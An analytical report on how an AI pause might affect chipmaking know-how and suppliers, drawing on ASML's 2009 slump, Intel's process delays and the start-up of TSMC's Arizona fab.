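Suppose the world's fabs have 100 units of capacity and need all of it. Each year they add 10 units for growth and replace 5 that wear out, so toolmakers receive orders for 15. If demand for chips then falls to 70, the fabs lose 30% of their business, but the toolmakers lose at least two thirds of theirs because nobody needs the 10 units for growth. The toolmakers may lose all of it, because a fab with idle machines doesn't have to replace the ones that wear out.

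The slump in tool orders lasts until demand catches up with capacity. If fabs keep replacing worn-out machines, capacity stays at 100 and demand has to climb back to that level. If they stop, capacity shrinks by 5 units a year and demand catches up sooner, but toolmakers sell nothing in the meantime.

| Yearly growth in demand after the fall | Time with 5 orders a year, if fabs keep replacing | Time with no orders, if they stop |
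|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7 years | 2.4 years |
| 5% | 7.3 years | 3.4 years |

The lower growth rate seems the better guess for a pause, given that Chiam and colleagues consider the phone and PC markets saturated.

Fabs also buy machines to move to a new node, even when they have spare capacity, and the example leaves out these orders. A pause that allowed new nodes would preserve them, while a ban on fabrication research would remove them too.

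### ASML in 2009

ASML, which makes the machines that print patterns on wafers, sold 151 machines in 2008 and 70 in 2009. Its revenue fell 46% in 2009, from €2,954 million to €1,596 million, and it lost €151 million, according to Evertiq (2010). TSMC's revenue fell only 11% that year.

New orders fell sooner and further. ASML took orders for 31 machines in the third quarter of 2008, according to a company filing on FinancialReports. In the next quarter it took orders for 13, and the trade magazine Silicon Semiconductor quoted its chief executive, Eric Meurice, describing a "virtual freeze in capital expenditure by most customers". Quarterly orders bottomed out at 8 machines, 74% below their level six months earlier.

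| Quarter | Machines ordered | Sales of machines | Sales of service and upgrades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2008 | 13 | €381m | €113m |
| Q1 2009 | 8 | €101m | €83m |
| Q2 2009 | 15 | €183m | €94m |
| Q3 2009 | 35 | €459m | €96m |
| Q4 2009 | 40 | €432m | €149m |
| Q1 2010 | 50 | €632m | €110m |

Even these figures overstate sales of new machines. Of the ten machines ASML sold in the second quarter, only four were new, and the other six were second-hand. After a pause, fabs that had expanded for AI would have spare EUV machines, which other chipmakers could buy before ordering new ones.

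Orders for advanced equipment recovered first. The average machine ordered from ASML cost €9.8 million at the end of 2008 and €23.9 million a year later. ASML said customers were buying many of its best machines to upgrade their technology. The slump in orders was shorter than in the worked example because chip output had recovered by autumn 2009.

ASML protected its research, spending about €0.5 billion on it in 2009, around 30% of its sales, according to its *2009 Annual Report* (2010). The European Investment Bank agreed to lend it €200 million to help pay for research and facilities for EUV, which had not yet been used to make chips for sale, as Silicon Semiconductor reported. ASML shipped the first trial EUV machine to a customer in 2010.

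ASML saved money mostly by cutting temporary staff, from 1,610 to 917 in the year to September 2009. Permanent staff fell only about 5%. Some practical skill in assembling machines must have left with the temporary workers, but within another six months ASML was taking orders for 50 machines a quarter and delivering 34.

### ASML's orders in 2026

ASML's orders now have much further to fall than they did in 2024. ASML (2024) reported orders of only €2.6 billion for the third quarter of that year. For the last quarter of 2025, ASML (2026) reported orders of €13.2 billion, including €7.4 billion for EUV, and a backlog of €38.8 billion, more than a year's sales. ASML has stopped publishing new bookings, so there are no such figures for 2026, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*.

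Everything ASML does publish suggests that orders are still rising. In July ASML (2026) called them "extremely strong" and raised its forecast for 2026 sales to between €43 billion and €45 billion. It can make about 65 standard EUV machines this year, plans to make 30% more in 2027 and is looking into another 30% for 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that customers keep raising their own forecasts. Even the larger output will not meet demand in 2027 and 2028, according to *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (Euronews, 2026). *Chip bellwether ASML says customers are already asking to place orders* (MarketWatch, 2026) reports interest in machines for 2030.

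ASML does not say how much of this depends on AI, but its forecasts allow a rough minimum. In October 2025, ASML (2025) said only that sales in 2026 would not be lower than the 2025 total, which came to €32.7 billion. The July forecast is about €11 billion higher than that total. If AI explains the difference, it accounts for about a quarter of this year's sales. The true share must be larger, because AI also contributed to sales in 2025. In *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen*, Dassen credits AI with much of that year's growth, from both foundries and makers of HBM and other memory. New orders depend on AI more than sales do, since they are mostly for extra capacity, and C.C. Wei has said that TSMC's extra spending on capacity is all related to AI.

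ASML could probably survive a repeat of 2009. From the last quarter of 2008 to the first quarter of 2009, its machine sales fell by 73% and its sales of service and upgrades fell by 27%. The same falls from the second quarter of 2026 would leave it with sales of about €3.8 billion a quarter. If its gross margin also fell to its 2009 level of 28.7%, it would make a gross profit of about €1.1 billion a quarter, while research would cost €1.2 billion and sales and administration €0.4 billion. It would lose about €2 billion a year, but it held €7.6 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026.

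So ASML could pay for its present research through more than three years of severe slump without cutting anything. Service work would also keep part of its staff practised, because fabs that make phone processors need their EUV machines maintained. The staff who build new machines would have the least to do, and ASML is about to hire and train many more of them.

### Suppliers with one customer

ASML's suppliers have fewer ways to replace lost work. Only Zeiss makes EUV mirrors to the required standard, only TRUMPF makes the laser, and only ASML buys either for this purpose. If ASML built a third as many machines, it would need a third as many sets of mirrors, or fewer while it used up its stock. Very little of their work is repair. A mirror polished almost to the smoothness of single atoms takes months to make, and the skill has no obvious use in a phone shop or a camera factory.

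Zeiss also makes microscopes, medical equipment and the lenses for ASML's older machines, so it could keep a core of optical specialists on other work. Many of the 800 or so other suppliers for each EUV machine are smaller, and a chipmaker might not learn which of them it depended on until one had closed.

Customers in this supply chain have funded their suppliers before. In 2012 Intel, TSMC and Samsung together bought 23% of ASML and promised it €1.38 billion for research, largely to speed up EUV. In 2016 ASML bought a quarter of Zeiss's chip optics business for €1 billion and agreed to put about €760 million more into that business's research and equipment. These companies expected to buy the products of that research and investment. In a pause, TSMC would have the same reason to support Zeiss only if it still planned to build new nodes for its phone customers.

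## Intel's lost lead and its recovery

TSMC kept its skills through its slumps, largely because its managers kept engineers working on the next node. Intel, which had the world's most advanced chipmaking processes for decades, lost its lead without a slump. In the late 2010s it had record sales and a research budget several times TSMC's, though part of that budget paid for chip design. It still brought out one node about three years late and the next one to two years late, and it spent most of a decade catching up. Steady production was evidently not enough to keep Intel good at developing new processes.

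### Three years late with 10 nanometres

In 2012 Intel began selling processors with FinFETs, transistors whose channel stands up from the silicon as a thin fin so the gate can control it from three sides. TSMC and Samsung brought FinFETs to market about three years later. Intel had been introducing a new node roughly every two years, but high defect density delayed its 14-nanometre process, and the first laptops that used it arrived in late 2014.

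On Intel's old two-year schedule, 10-nanometre chips would have gone on sale in 2016. In July 2015 Brian Krzanich, then Intel's chief executive, told investors to expect them in the second half of 2017. In April 2018 Intel said it was shipping them in low volume and postponed volume production to 2019. Laptops with these chips reached shops in quantity in September 2019, and server processors followed in April 2021.

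| Process | Target | Main products on sale | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nm | 2016 | September 2019 | about 3 years |
| 7 nm, later renamed Intel 4 | 2021 for a graphics chip, 2022 for processors | December 2023 | 1 to 2 years |
| 18A | early 2025 | January 2026 | about 1 year |

A new node traditionally doubles the number of transistors in a given area, but Intel had aimed for 2.7 times as many with its 10-nanometre process. By Intel's own count, the 14-nanometre process fitted 37.5 million transistors into a square millimetre, and the 10-nanometre process was to fit 100.8 million.

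Intel also had to do this without EUV, which was not ready for production when Intel settled the design. The older light can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure. To get finer lines, a fab coats the sides of each printed line with another material and then removes the original, leaving two lines in place of one. One round of this reduces the spacing to about 40 nanometres, and a second reduces it to about 20. Intel chose a spacing of 36 nanometres for its tightest wires, which was just too fine for one round. TSMC stopped at 40 nanometres for the wiring of its rival N7 process, so one round was enough.

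The fab then needs more masks to cut the lines into separate wires. Krzanich told investors in April 2018 that some layers took five or six patterning steps, and blamed those steps for the low yield. That fits Leachman's point that the defect densities of separate steps add up.

Intel also switched from copper to cobalt for the lowest two layers of wiring. Copper wires need a lining to stop the copper from leaking into the insulation, and in a very thin wire the lining takes up much of the width. Cobalt conducts less well than copper, but it needs less lining and withstands heavy current better. Intel also moved some electrical contacts from beside the transistors' gates to directly on top of them, which saves space but leaves little room for misalignment. With so many new techniques in one process, engineers probably found it harder to tell which one had ruined a wafer.

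The first 10-nanometre product suggests how bad the yield was. It was a two-core laptop processor of about 0.7 cm², and Intel sold it with the built-in graphics switched off. By the simple yield formula, about 70% of chips that small would work even at a defect density of 0.5 per cm². Intel is unlikely to have held back a chip with that yield, so either the defect density was much higher or many chips failed for other reasons, such as running too slowly.

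### The 7-nanometre delay

On 23 July 2020 Intel announced that the yield of its 7-nanometre process was about twelve months behind its internal target, and that processors made with it would come about six months later than planned. Bob Swan, Krzanich's successor, said engineers had found a type of defect that was lowering the yield. He was prepared to use other companies' fabs if Intel's own were not ready.

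This second failure is harder to blame on one over-ambitious plan. Intel had set a more modest density target for 7 nanometres and planned to use EUV, and it said it had given the work to a largely separate team. But Pat Gelsinger told investors in March 2021, a month after becoming chief executive, that the original design had limited the use of EUV, which made the process more complicated. He said Intel had since simplified the process and more than doubled the number of EUV steps.

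Intel invested more in ASML's work on EUV than TSMC or Samsung did, but TSMC began selling chips made with EUV in 2019 and Intel only at the end of 2023. Practice in using a machine evidently matters much more than access to it.

Senior people also lost their jobs over the delay. Within days of the announcement, Intel said that Murthy Renduchintala, its chief engineering officer, would leave, and it put Ann Kelleher in charge of process development. Swan left when Gelsinger arrived.

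### Orders were not the problem

Intel's revenue rose from $55 billion in 2015 to $78 billion in 2020. It spent more than $12 billion on research in each of those years, and from 2018 to 2020 it had enough money left over to buy back about $38 billion of its own shares. In September 2018 Swan told customers that processors were in tight supply and promised another $1 billion for Intel's 14-nanometre factories.

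Intel also retained its ability to run its existing lines. Its engineers kept improving the 14-nanometre process for years, and successive versions produced faster chips. Of the three kinds of loss that an AI pause might cause, Intel suffered only one, falling behind on new nodes. Years of high output on one node did not prevent trouble with the next, which is consistent with Irwin and Klenow's finding that experience carried over poorly between generations of memory chips.

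Intel's case therefore doesn't support the idea that know-how fades because orders fall. But it is a reason to doubt that phone orders alone would keep leading-edge chipmaking advancing, since Intel got stuck even though it had the orders.

### Bad bets, lost staff and the missing iPhone

Intel's leaders mostly blamed its technical choices. Swan said in 2019 that the company had set a more aggressive goal just as each new node was getting harder. Intel's later decisions support this explanation. For Intel 4, it went back to cobalt-coated copper in the lowest wires and replaced much of the repeated patterning with EUV. That process reached the market, and Intel 3, an improved version, followed in 2024.

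TSMC had meanwhile taken smaller steps. It introduced FinFETs in 2015 while keeping much the same wiring as in its previous node. It began selling 10-nanometre chips in 2017 and 7-nanometre chips in 2018, and only then used EUV, at first for just a few layers. If one of these steps had failed, TSMC's engineers would have had fewer possible causes to investigate.

Another explanation is that Intel lost too many experienced people. In April 2016, while it was developing its 10-nanometre process, Intel announced that it would cut up to 12,000 jobs, or 11% of its staff. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the 2,300 people dismissed in one round that May had a median age of 49, seven years higher than that of the employees who stayed. Hatch and Dyer found that high turnover slows learning, so it is plausible that the cuts did some damage.

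The 2016 cuts came too late to cause the first 10-nanometre delay, which Krzanich had announced nine months earlier. Intel had chosen the density target and the new metal even before that. The cuts could have slowed the work of fixing the process, and they might have contributed to the 7-nanometre trouble. It's hard to say more because the totals don't show how many of those who left were process engineers.

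A third explanation starts with Intel's decision not to make a chip for the iPhone. Before the phone's launch in 2007, Apple asked Intel to make the chip at a fixed price. Paul Otellini, then Intel's chief executive, told The Atlantic in 2013 that Intel declined because the price was below its forecast cost. He added that the forecast had been wrong and that sales were about a hundred times what anyone had expected.

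Intel later tried to make phone processors, but its mobile division lost $4.2 billion in 2014 on revenue of $202 million, and Intel gave up in 2016. Samsung made the iPhone's early processors. TSMC took over most of the work from 2014, and Apple's orders then helped finance each new TSMC node.

Apple's business probably would not have rescued Intel's 10-nanometre process. Intel already had plenty of money and orders, and Apple could not have made cobalt easier to work with. But a customer that needed a better chip every autumn might have pushed Intel toward smaller, safer steps. PC makers had few alternatives to Intel before AMD recovered in 2017, so they could do little but wait when a process was late.

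Phone orders help explain why Intel's delays let TSMC overtake it. Apple's orders gave TSMC the money to keep advancing while Intel was stuck. If Intel had been the only company at the leading edge, the same mistakes would have held back the whole industry for three years, but no one would have overtaken Intel.

Bad technical bets are therefore the best explanation for Intel's delays, and the volume of phone chips TSMC made is a large part of why it got ahead. Neither explanation requires know-how to have decayed. Intel's ability to introduce a new process may have weakened between 2014 and 2019, when it brought none into full production, but the failures behind the delays began too early for that gap to have caused them.

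### The cost of catching up

In July 2021 Gelsinger announced a plan to complete five nodes in four years, from Intel 7, a new name for an improved 10-nanometre process, to 18A. In September 2024 Intel skipped the fourth node, 20A, and bought from TSMC the processors it had planned to make on it. Intel still said in 2024 that 18A would return it to "process leadership in 2025".

Intel's 18A process introduced two large changes at once, which was a risk after the 10-nanometre experience. The gate now surrounds the transistor's channel, and power comes through the back of the wafer. Intel announced in October 2025 that Fab 52, its new 18A factory in Arizona, was fully operational. The first laptops with 18A chips went on sale in January 2026, and Intel's *Annual Report 2025* reported over 200 planned computer designs.

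By July that number had passed 400, according to the second-quarter edition of Intel's *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026), and Intel had launched its first 18A server processor, Clearwater Forest. 18A wafer output had grown by more than half in one quarter and was about 25% above target.

The manufacturing cost of the main laptop chip had meanwhile fallen by roughly half since the start of the year. At Irwin and Klenow's learning rate of 20% per doubling of cumulative output, halving the cost takes just over three doublings, or roughly nine times the output. Such an increase is plausible for a process that only entered volume production at the end of 2025, though busier factories also lower the cost per chip by spreading fixed costs over more chips.

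The recovery has been very expensive. Intel puts its spending on American factories and equipment from 2021 to 2026 at nearly $100 billion. Its manufacturing division also lost about $7 billion in 2023, $13 billion in 2024 and $10 billion in 2025. It lost another $2.4 billion and $2.1 billion in the first two quarters of 2026, and Hsiao (2026), in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss*, reports a loss of $1.9 billion for the third. These losses total about $37 billion. Much of that is depreciation on new machines, so adding it to the $100 billion would count some spending twice.

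Even so, Intel has not clearly retaken the lead. The research firm TechInsights estimated in 2025 that TSMC's N2 would fit about 313 million transistors into a square millimetre, and Intel's 18A about 238 million. But Intel was the first to deliver power through the back of the wafer in volume production, ahead of TSMC's comparable process, A16.

### How good 18A's yield is

Lip-Bu Tan, who replaced Gelsinger in March 2025, told a conference in Austin on 18 November 2026 that 18A yield was "now at 70%". Rojas (2026), in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*, points out that Tan did not say which measure of yield he was using.

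Under the simple formula, a 70% yield implies a defect density of about 0.36 per cm² if the chips are 1 cm², or about 0.18 if they are 2 cm². TSMC's N5 had reached 0.10 to 0.11 soon after volume production began, so at either chip size 18A is well behind N5 at a similar stage.

Earlier figures for 18A are hard to reconcile. In August 2024 Intel said its defect density was below 0.40 defects per cm², which implies a yield of at least 67% for a 1 cm² chip. A year later Reuters reported, citing people familiar with the tests, that only about 10% of the new laptop chips met Intel's specifications. Intel's finance chief, David Zinsner, said the yield was better than that. If both figures were roughly right, most of the rejected chips must have been too slow or used too much power, problems that a count of random defects would miss. The 70% figure is therefore good news mainly because Intel is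 selling the chips in quantity and their cost is falling.

Intel 3 shows how long yield problems can last. In October 2026, more than two years after the first Intel 3 processors went on sale, Tan told investors that the node's yield and production time were still limiting the supply of server chips. Martin (2026), in *Intel's CEO Is 'Disappointed' It Couldn't Meet 'Strong' CPU Demand*, also reports that supply was limited by a shortage of the boards on which Intel mounts its chips and by an explosion that killed two workers at its fab in Israel.

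Nearly all of this learning has come from Intel's own products. In the second quarter of 2026, outside customers provided $293 million of the manufacturing division's $5.8 billion revenue, about 5%, and other parts of Intel provided the rest. Sales of ordinary laptops have funded 18A's early production, much as phone sales funded TSMC's new nodes, so 18A would keep its first and largest group of users during an AI pause.

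### The threat to drop 14A

Intel warned in July 2025 that it might pause or abandon 14A, the node after 18A, and later nodes if it did not win a significant outside customer. In its quarterly report, the SEC's *Form 10-Q* (2025), filed with the American securities regulator on 24 July, Intel wrote that without such a customer it faced the prospect that "it will not be economical to develop and manufacture Intel 14A" and the nodes after it. hist78 (2025) reproduces the passage in *Intel Reports Second-Quarter 2025 Financial Results*, a discussion on the chip industry forum SemiWiki.

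Even if demand fell short, Intel expected to keep making most of its products in its own fabs until at least 2030, using processes up to 18A-P, an improved version of 18A. It reserved the option of buying more advanced chips from another foundry. Intel would therefore have kept using its existing know-how for years but stopped developing more.

In a memo to staff the same day, Tan wrote that Intel had invested "too much, too soon – without adequate demand". There would be "no more blank checks", and spending on 14A would depend on confirmed commitments from customers. Tan cancelled planned plants in Germany and Poland and slowed construction in Ohio. He planned to end the year with about 75,000 employees, after cutting roughly 15% of the workforce and half the layers of management.

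18A's output and yield rose in the year after those cuts. A company can evidently cut many jobs and still keep the know-how for a process it is bringing into production, at least for a while. Any harm to later nodes would take longer to appear.

Participants in the SemiWiki discussion gave two reasons the warning could be self-fulfilling. One argued that few customers would spend the hundreds of millions of dollars needed to design a chip for a new process after Intel had said publicly that it might cancel it. Another pointed out that a company that paid to keep Intel going would be helping its competitors, who could use the fabs later without having paid, and concluded that governments should provide the money.

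In August 2025 the American government agreed to turn grants and other promised aid into a stake of about 10% in Intel. SoftBank and Nvidia also agreed to buy shares. None of these deals gave Intel an outside customer for its 14A manufacturing process. In October The Next Platform's *Fixing Intel Foundry Is Like Stopping Tripping Down The Stairs* (2025) still called 14A's situation "particularly dire", because Intel's own products could not cover the cost alone.

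### How demand saved 14A

Intel's situation changed in 2026, when companies building AI data centres began ordering far more ordinary server processors to work alongside their accelerators. Intel could not make enough of them. In April, Tan said in Intel's first-quarter *CEO/CFO Earnings Call Comments* (2026) that the company had assigned more of its own future products to its 14A process, partly because other advanced capacity was so scarce. 14A also had better yield and performance than 18A had at the same stage, though 18A had set a low standard.

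Intel gained an outside customer the same month. Mujtaba reports in *Winning Tesla With 14A Is A Big Boost For Intel’s Foundry Business* that Tesla will use 14A for Terafab, a giant chip factory that Elon Musk's companies are planning, largely for AI chips. According to OnMSFT, Tan will not name other customers unless they want to be named, so nobody outside Intel can be sure how many there are.

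In July Intel fully committed to 14A. It plans trial production for its own products in the second half of 2027 and high-volume production in 2028. Tan cited encouraging progress with outside customers and greater demand for Intel's own chips. This was a looser test than the confirmed commitments he had asked for a year earlier, since Intel had said in April that it expected early design commitments only between the second half of 2026 and the first half of 2027.

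Intel's spending plans changed just as quickly. At the start of 2026 it expected to spend no more on buildings and machines than in 2025. By July it expected to spend more than $20 billion, and significantly more again in 2027. James (2026) observes in *Intel's fab roadmap examined* that Intel had cancelled fabs in three countries and then run out of capacity. Like TSMC after 2023, Intel had cut back shortly before it needed the capacity.

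Intel still had few outside customers at the end of the year. The company that signed up in November, which Intel has not named, will use 18A-P. Socionext, a Japanese chip designer, had already announced in August that it would use the same process (Stan, 2026, *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer*). According to unconfirmed reports, Apple will also use it for Macs, which would give Intel a version of the business it turned down two decades ago.

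Zinsner said in December that several customers were also considering buying shares in Intel, according to EconoTimes' *Intel CFO Says Foundry Clients Are Considering Equity Investments* (2026). Shilov (2026) adds in *Intel Foundry customers mulling equity investments, CFO reveals* that they might instead prepay for chips, and that Intel says it does not need to raise money.

### 14A without the AI boom

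An AI pause would remove much of the demand that led Intel to commit to 14A. Intel says about 70% of its revenue comes from "AI-driven businesses", but a pause would threaten a smaller share than that. The figure appears to include all its data-centre sales and AI PCs, which are mostly ordinary laptops with extra circuits for running small AI models. People would still buy laptops during a pause.

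The growth in data-centre sales is a better guide. These sales reached $6.3 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up 59% from about $4.0 billion a year earlier. If they fell back to $4.0 billion and nothing else changed, Intel's quarterly revenue would drop from $16.1 billion to about $13.8 billion. Revenue was $12.9 billion in the quarter before Intel warned that it might abandon 14A.

Intel would be better placed to continue than it was then. It held about $30 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026 and raised another $20 billion by selling shares in August. Each month of work on 14A also leaves less to pay for. A pause might help Intel's PC business too. Xinhua's *Intel Q3 revenue rises 21 pct, net income falls 18 pct* (2026) puts its PC and related revenue at $8.1 billion in the third quarter. Martin reports that Intel expected PC sales to fall by 20% in the fourth quarter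 because the AI boom had made memory scarce and expensive.

But Tan argued in 2025 that 14A needed both Intel's own products and a large outside customer to earn back its cost. A pause would put Terafab in doubt and weaken the case for Intel's server chips. If the pause began before 14A reached volume production, Intel would have good reason to stay with 18A-P, as it described in the filing, and leave TSMC, and perhaps Samsung, to develop later nodes.

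## TSMC's Arizona plant and its workforce

Intel lost its lead because it struggled to develop new processes. TSMC had a seemingly easier task in Phoenix, Arizona, where it set out to repeat what it was already doing in Taiwan. It still took three and a half years to get from the start of construction to volume production, and it quarrelled with its builders and some of its own engineers along the way. These troubles are weak evidence that chipmaking know-how is fragile, because moving know-how is a different problem from keeping it, and the fab reached normal yields soon after it opened.

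### From $12 billion to $265 billion

In May 2020 TSMC (2020) announced a fab that would process 20,000 wafers a month on N5, starting in 2024, at a total cost of about $12 billion through 2029. Construction began in April 2021. In December 2022, as the first machines arrived, TSMC (2022) switched the plan to N4, an improved version of N5, and added a second fab for N3.

In July 2023, Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told investors that N4 production in Arizona would slip to 2025 (Fierce Sensors, *TSMC's Arizona plant delayed into 2025 amid worker shortage*). On the January 2024 earnings call, he said the second fab would also be a year or two late, according to TechPowerUp's *TSMC Delays Launch of Arizona Phase 2 Facility*.

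| Date of plan | First fab | Second fab | Total investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | N5 in 2024 | none | $12bn |
| December 2022 | N4 in 2024 | N3 in 2026 | $40bn |
| July 2023 | N4 in 2025 | N3 in 2026 | $40bn |
| January 2024 | N4 in 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | $40bn |
| January 2026 | N4, running since late 2024 | N3 in late 2027 | $165bn |
| July 2026 | N4, running since late 2024 | N3 in late 2027 | $265bn |

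The first fab beat the revised schedule. TSMC says high-volume production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, within the target year it had set in 2020. But the process was no longer new. N5 was entering volume production when TSMC announced the fab, and by the time the fab started production, TSMC had been making N3 chips in Taiwan for almost two years.

GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) describes the site on 5 December 2026, the day after the groundbreaking. Only the first fab was making chips. TSMC had finished the second building in 2025, and Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) reported that the company would start moving machines in during the last quarter of 2026. The third fab should get its machines from September 2027 and make N2 and A16 chips by the end of the decade. TSMC also plans to bring A14 to Phoenix but has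 given no date.

The first packaging plant is further off. TSMC aims to offer CoWoS in Phoenix before 2029, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The expansion announced in July brings the number of planned fabs and packaging plants to 12, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026).

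Apple says the first fab is making more than 100 million chips for its products in 2026, including chips for iPhones, iPads and watches. If the chips averaged 1 cm² and the defect density was 0.1 per cm², making them would take about 13,000 wafers a month, or two thirds of the output TSMC planned in 2020. The true number is probably lower, since many of the chips are likely smaller. Either way, a good part of the fab's work is on products other than AI accelerators.

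### Too few people to install the machines

*TSMC Overseas Fabs* (Patel, Lee and Koch, 2025) divides construction of a TSMC fab into three stages. Contractors put up the foundations, frame and walls, then fit the clean room, power and piping, and finally connect each chipmaking machine. Liu described a shortage of people who knew how to install equipment in a fab. About 12,000 people were already working on the site, so TSMC was short of that skill more than of workers in general.

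TSMC's way of building made that skill harder to find. Many chipmakers hire one firm to deliver a complete plant, but TSMC puts each job out to tender and directs the contractors itself. In Taiwan it can do this quickly because the same contractors have built its fabs over the past decade. These contractors therefore held much of the know-how for building a TSMC fab, and TSMC had to bring some of them to Arizona.

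Pay and conditions also contributed. Union representatives told Harris (2023) that on 10 July 2023 TSMC's electricians learned they would lose the $5 an hour bonus on top of their $33.65 base pay. At least 50 left for other jobs. A week later the bonus was restored, and TSMC offered a union contractor 25 non-union workers from Taiwan to replace those who had left. The contractor refused the offer. One representative suspected that TSMC had created the shortage on purpose. TSMC declined to comment.

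The electricians' union had 120 vacancies that month and nobody to send. Phoenix had passed 43°C on 18 days in a row that summer. The pipefitters, who earned more, had less trouble filling jobs. Higher pay would probably have attracted more electricians, but they would not necessarily have known TSMC's equipment.

TSMC may also have had reasons to go slowly. In *TSMC complains it can't find enough skilled workers*, Gordon (2023) points to the weak chip market, in which TSMC expected its sales to fall by about 10% that year. Todd Achilles, a former Hewlett-Packard executive who studies the industry, told Harris that TSMC was complaining to get more from the government. TSMC was hoping for as much as $15 billion in public support. The delay is therefore a poor measure of how much skill was missing.

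### The dispute over workers from Taiwan

TSMC planned to bring in experienced technicians from Taiwan, reportedly about 500, to speed up the installation. On 24 July 2023, UA Local 469, a union of about 4,000 pipefitters, plumbers, welders and other technicians, launched a petition asking elected officials to block the visas. The union accused TSMC of misrepresenting the skills of Arizona's workers. A spokesperson for the building unions told Manufacturing Dive that their members had been doing this type of work at Intel's plants in the state for years.

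TSMC answered that the visiting workers knew these machines, would stay only temporarily and would train local workers. This was close to the unions' position, since they wanted training in TSMC's technology and equipment, like the training they had developed with Intel. Evidently, workers with experience of one chipmaker's fabs still had something to learn about another's.

TSMC and the unions reached an agreement in December 2023, when union members made up about a quarter of the construction workforce, according to the Taipei Times (2023). In the text, published in Greater Phoenix Economic Council's *TSMC Arizona, AZBTC agree to workforce partnership* (2023), TSMC promised to help develop union training programmes and share its safety records. A joint committee would meet quarterly and forecast once a year how many workers the site would need. TSMC and its suppliers could still employ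 foreign workers with specialised experience when circumstances required it.

Union objections continued after the agreement. In January 2025 the national federation of building unions, NABTU (2025), cited news reports that about half the workers at the plant had come from Taiwan. It objected that TSMC was using visas meant for other purposes. It argued that the company should have brought in construction workers on a visa that requires the government to check first that no qualified Americans are available.

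### Training, working culture and turnover

Gordon reports that TSMC also sent new American engineers to Taiwan for as long as 18 months to prepare them to run the fab. That is longer than the six months to a year that Appleyard and colleagues found at Multiplex Electronics. Long visits make sense if much of the skill is tacit, because trainees have to watch experienced people fix problems on a working line.

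American trainees also clashed with veteran staff during the visits and disliked the top-down management. One engineer wrote on the employer review site Glassdoor, "Twelve-hour days are standard, weekend shifts are common," and another thought TSMC was not ready for America.

Liu responded to the complaints by saying that people unwilling to be on duty should not work in the industry. He is partly right, since a fab runs day and night and a fault can keep spoiling wafers until someone finds it. But Intel also runs fabs around the clock in nearby Chandler, and according to Gordon it pays well for scarce engineers. TSMC pays above the market rate in Taiwan but has less of a pay advantage in Phoenix.

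An unhappy engineer could therefore leave without moving house and take up to 18 months of training with them. Such turnover should slow a fab's learning, and Hatch and Dyer's results suggest that TSMC could not easily make up for it by hiring from Intel.

TSMC could send more people from Taiwan instead, but Patel and colleagues note that it has a limited number of Taiwanese engineers available to start up foreign fabs. If about half the workforce in early 2025 was Taiwanese, the fab's early results are good evidence that TSMC can move its own teams, but weaker evidence that newly trained Americans could run the process without them.

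### Permits and missing suppliers

Some of the time it takes to build in Phoenix goes to getting permits, which has nothing to do with skill. Patel and colleagues find that permits take about twice as long in the United States as in Taiwan, where the government sets a maximum time for some approvals.

The lack of nearby suppliers was a more lasting problem. Cliff Hou, a senior TSMC executive, said in 2025 that the company's model in Taiwan depends on getting anything it needs within an hour. The science park around its Hsinchu headquarters has at least 189 chip-related companies. Most of TSMC's raw material suppliers had not opened plants in Arizona by late 2025, so the company still relied heavily on Asia.

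Dan Kim, former chief economist of the American government's chip subsidy programme, says in ChinaTalk's *The Future of Economic Security with Dan Kim and Chris Miller* that Taiwanese suppliers told him to come back when there was a third fab. Until then, the volume would be too small to justify a local plant, and exporting from Taiwan would make more sense.

TSMC runs its own gas systems in Taiwan but relies on an outside company, Linde, in Phoenix. Patel and colleagues report that an outage at Linde's facility in 2025 sent impure gas into the fab and ruined millions of dollars' worth of wafers. They link the outage to a drop in the Arizona subsidiary's profit. TrendForce's *TSMC Arizona Hit by Q3 Profit Drop* (2025) reports that this profit fell 99%, from 4.2 billion Taiwan dollars in the second quarter to 41 million in the third. If an AI pause drove specialised suppliers out of business,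 fabs could have similar problems even if their engineers had kept all their know-how.

### How good the yields are

In October 2024 Rick Cassidy, the head of TSMC Arizona, said that early yields in Phoenix were about four percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan. Patel and colleagues give two reasons to put little weight on this. TSMC had already mass-produced 4-nanometre chips in Taiwan for more than two years, so Phoenix received a process whose settings other engineers had refined. The early products in Phoenix were also small, mostly phone processors and pieces of AMD processors of about 1 cm², while a fab in Tainan was making Nvidia chips of nearly 8 cm².

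Large chips have much lower yields than small ones at the same defect density, so two equally good fabs could differ by four points because of a small difference in their product mix. If both fabs had made the same 1 cm² chip, yields of 94% in Phoenix and 90% in Taiwan would mean that Phoenix had about 40% fewer defects. That would be a large improvement for a new fab copying an older one's process, so a difference in products is the more likely explanation.

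Later statements are more modest. TSMC says the Phoenix fab's yield is comparable to that of its fabs in Taiwan, and the City of Phoenix repeated this when TSMC expanded the project in July 2026. Kim also calls the yields competitive and thinks they gave TSMC the confidence to build more. None of the three gives a defect density. The customers' behaviour is better evidence, since Apple is taking chips by the hundred million and AMD has validated its fifth-generation server processors on the Phoenix line.

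So TSMC probably did match its Taiwanese yields in Arizona within about two years of the first machines arriving. Matching the yield of a process that other people have already debugged is easier than raising it the first time, but it is what matters for restarting production from an existing recipe.

### What the chips cost

Morris Chang predicted in 2022 that American efforts to bring chipmaking home would be "a very expensive exercise in futility". Chang had experience of making chips in America. In 1996 TSMC and three of its customers set up WaferTech, a fab in Washington state, where nearly every cost exceeded the estimate. TSMC needed four years to get it running normally, and even then its profit margin on the same products was 20% to 25% lower than at TSMC's Taiwanese fabs.

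TSMC does not publish the cost of a wafer from Phoenix, but it told investors in July 2026 that starting up its overseas fabs, which include new ones in Japan and Germany, would lower the whole company's gross margin by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four points later. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making the chips, was 67.7% in the second quarter.

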